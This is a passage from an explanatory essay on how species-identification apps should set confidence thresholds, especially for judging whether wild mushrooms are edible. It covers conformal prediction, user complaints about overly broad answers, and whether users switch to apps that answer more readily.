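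No current app can be shown to meet the 99.99% standard. To be reasonably sure that fewer than one in 10,000 of an app's "edible" answers is a poisonous mushroom, a tester would have to check about 30,000 of those answers without finding a mistake. Quesma's chatbot test, among the larger ones on mushrooms, used 1,040 photographs. Conformal prediction doesn't solve this problem. To list the death cap for 99.99% of death cap photographs, it would need at least 9,999 checked photographs of death caps. With that minimum, the threshold would be the worst score among them, so the death cap would probably appear on nearly every list.

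The formula leaves out a third choice, asking an expert who can examine the mushroom in person. If the expert is always right and the trip costs c, going is worth p − c on average. The walker's mushroom has a 63% chance of being a greencracked brittlegill, so the trip is worthwhile if it costs less than 63% of the value of the meal. A score far too low to justify eating a mushroom can therefore justify taking it to a pharmacist. Real experts make mistakes, so a cautious person would still want the expert's identification to meet the threshold.

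A single confidence cut-off therefore can't suit both a user labelling a holiday photograph and one deciding whether something is safe to eat, and the app usually can't tell which it is dealing with. A developer could have the app ask users their purpose, or never have it say whether a species is edible.

### Do users find cautious answers useless?

Some users complain about broad answers. *senseless caution how it could be adressed*, a post on an iNaturalist site, objects that the classifier recommends "Class Ginkgoopsida" for a ginkgo tree, although the class contains only that one species. *Don't suggest genus for monotypic genera (computer vision)*, a forum thread, makes the same complaint about a genus with a single species. These complaints are right because a group with one member has the same score as the member, so the broader name loses detail and gains no accuracy. An app should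 offer the species in those cases, but the complaints don't count against broad answers that prevent mistakes.

Other iNaturalist users have the opposite complaint. In *AI bad fail* (2017), a member describes "suspiciously precise" species names from high school students, mainly for mushrooms, based on limited photographs. The member was often fairly sure that a name was wrong but didn't know enough to say so. The app already showed a broader recommendation above the list of species then, so some students may have skipped it and chosen a species.

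The nearest experimental evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who asked people what they would pay to keep their display for another 16 images. The answers averaged $1.78 for the conformal sets, $1.84 for ten names and $1.70 for a single name, and these differences could be due to chance. People therefore saw some value in a list, though they seem to have slightly undervalued the conformal sets, which had earned them a little more than the other displays. In the experiment on chatbots that hedged with "I'm not sure", people were less inclined to use the system again, which suggests that doubt expressed in words may put people off more than a list does.

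Seek often names only a broad group and still has up to 1.8 million users a month, so a cautious app can attract many users. But Seek is free, and many of its users are families on a walk, who may care less about the exact species than a gardener with a sick dog does.

Nobody seems to have measured whether people who get no answer switch to an app that answers more readily, though switching would take only seconds. In the invented example of 1,000 photographs, an app with a cut-off of 0.80 withholds an answer for 300, and it would have been wrong about 140 of them. If every user took those 300 photographs to an equally accurate app that always answers, the total number of wrong names would be the same as with no cut-off. If the second app were wrong about 200 of the 300, the cut-off would lead to more wrong names once more than 70% of the users switched.

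A developer can make users less tempted to switch apps by giving them something to do instead of only declining to answer. For the roadside plant, the app could answer "a plant in the carrot family, possibly poison hemlock", show a picture of each of the three most likely species, and ask for a photograph of the stem. Wild carrot has a hairy stem, while poison hemlock has a smooth one, usually with purple blotches. A beginner can check this without knowing either plant or touching it.
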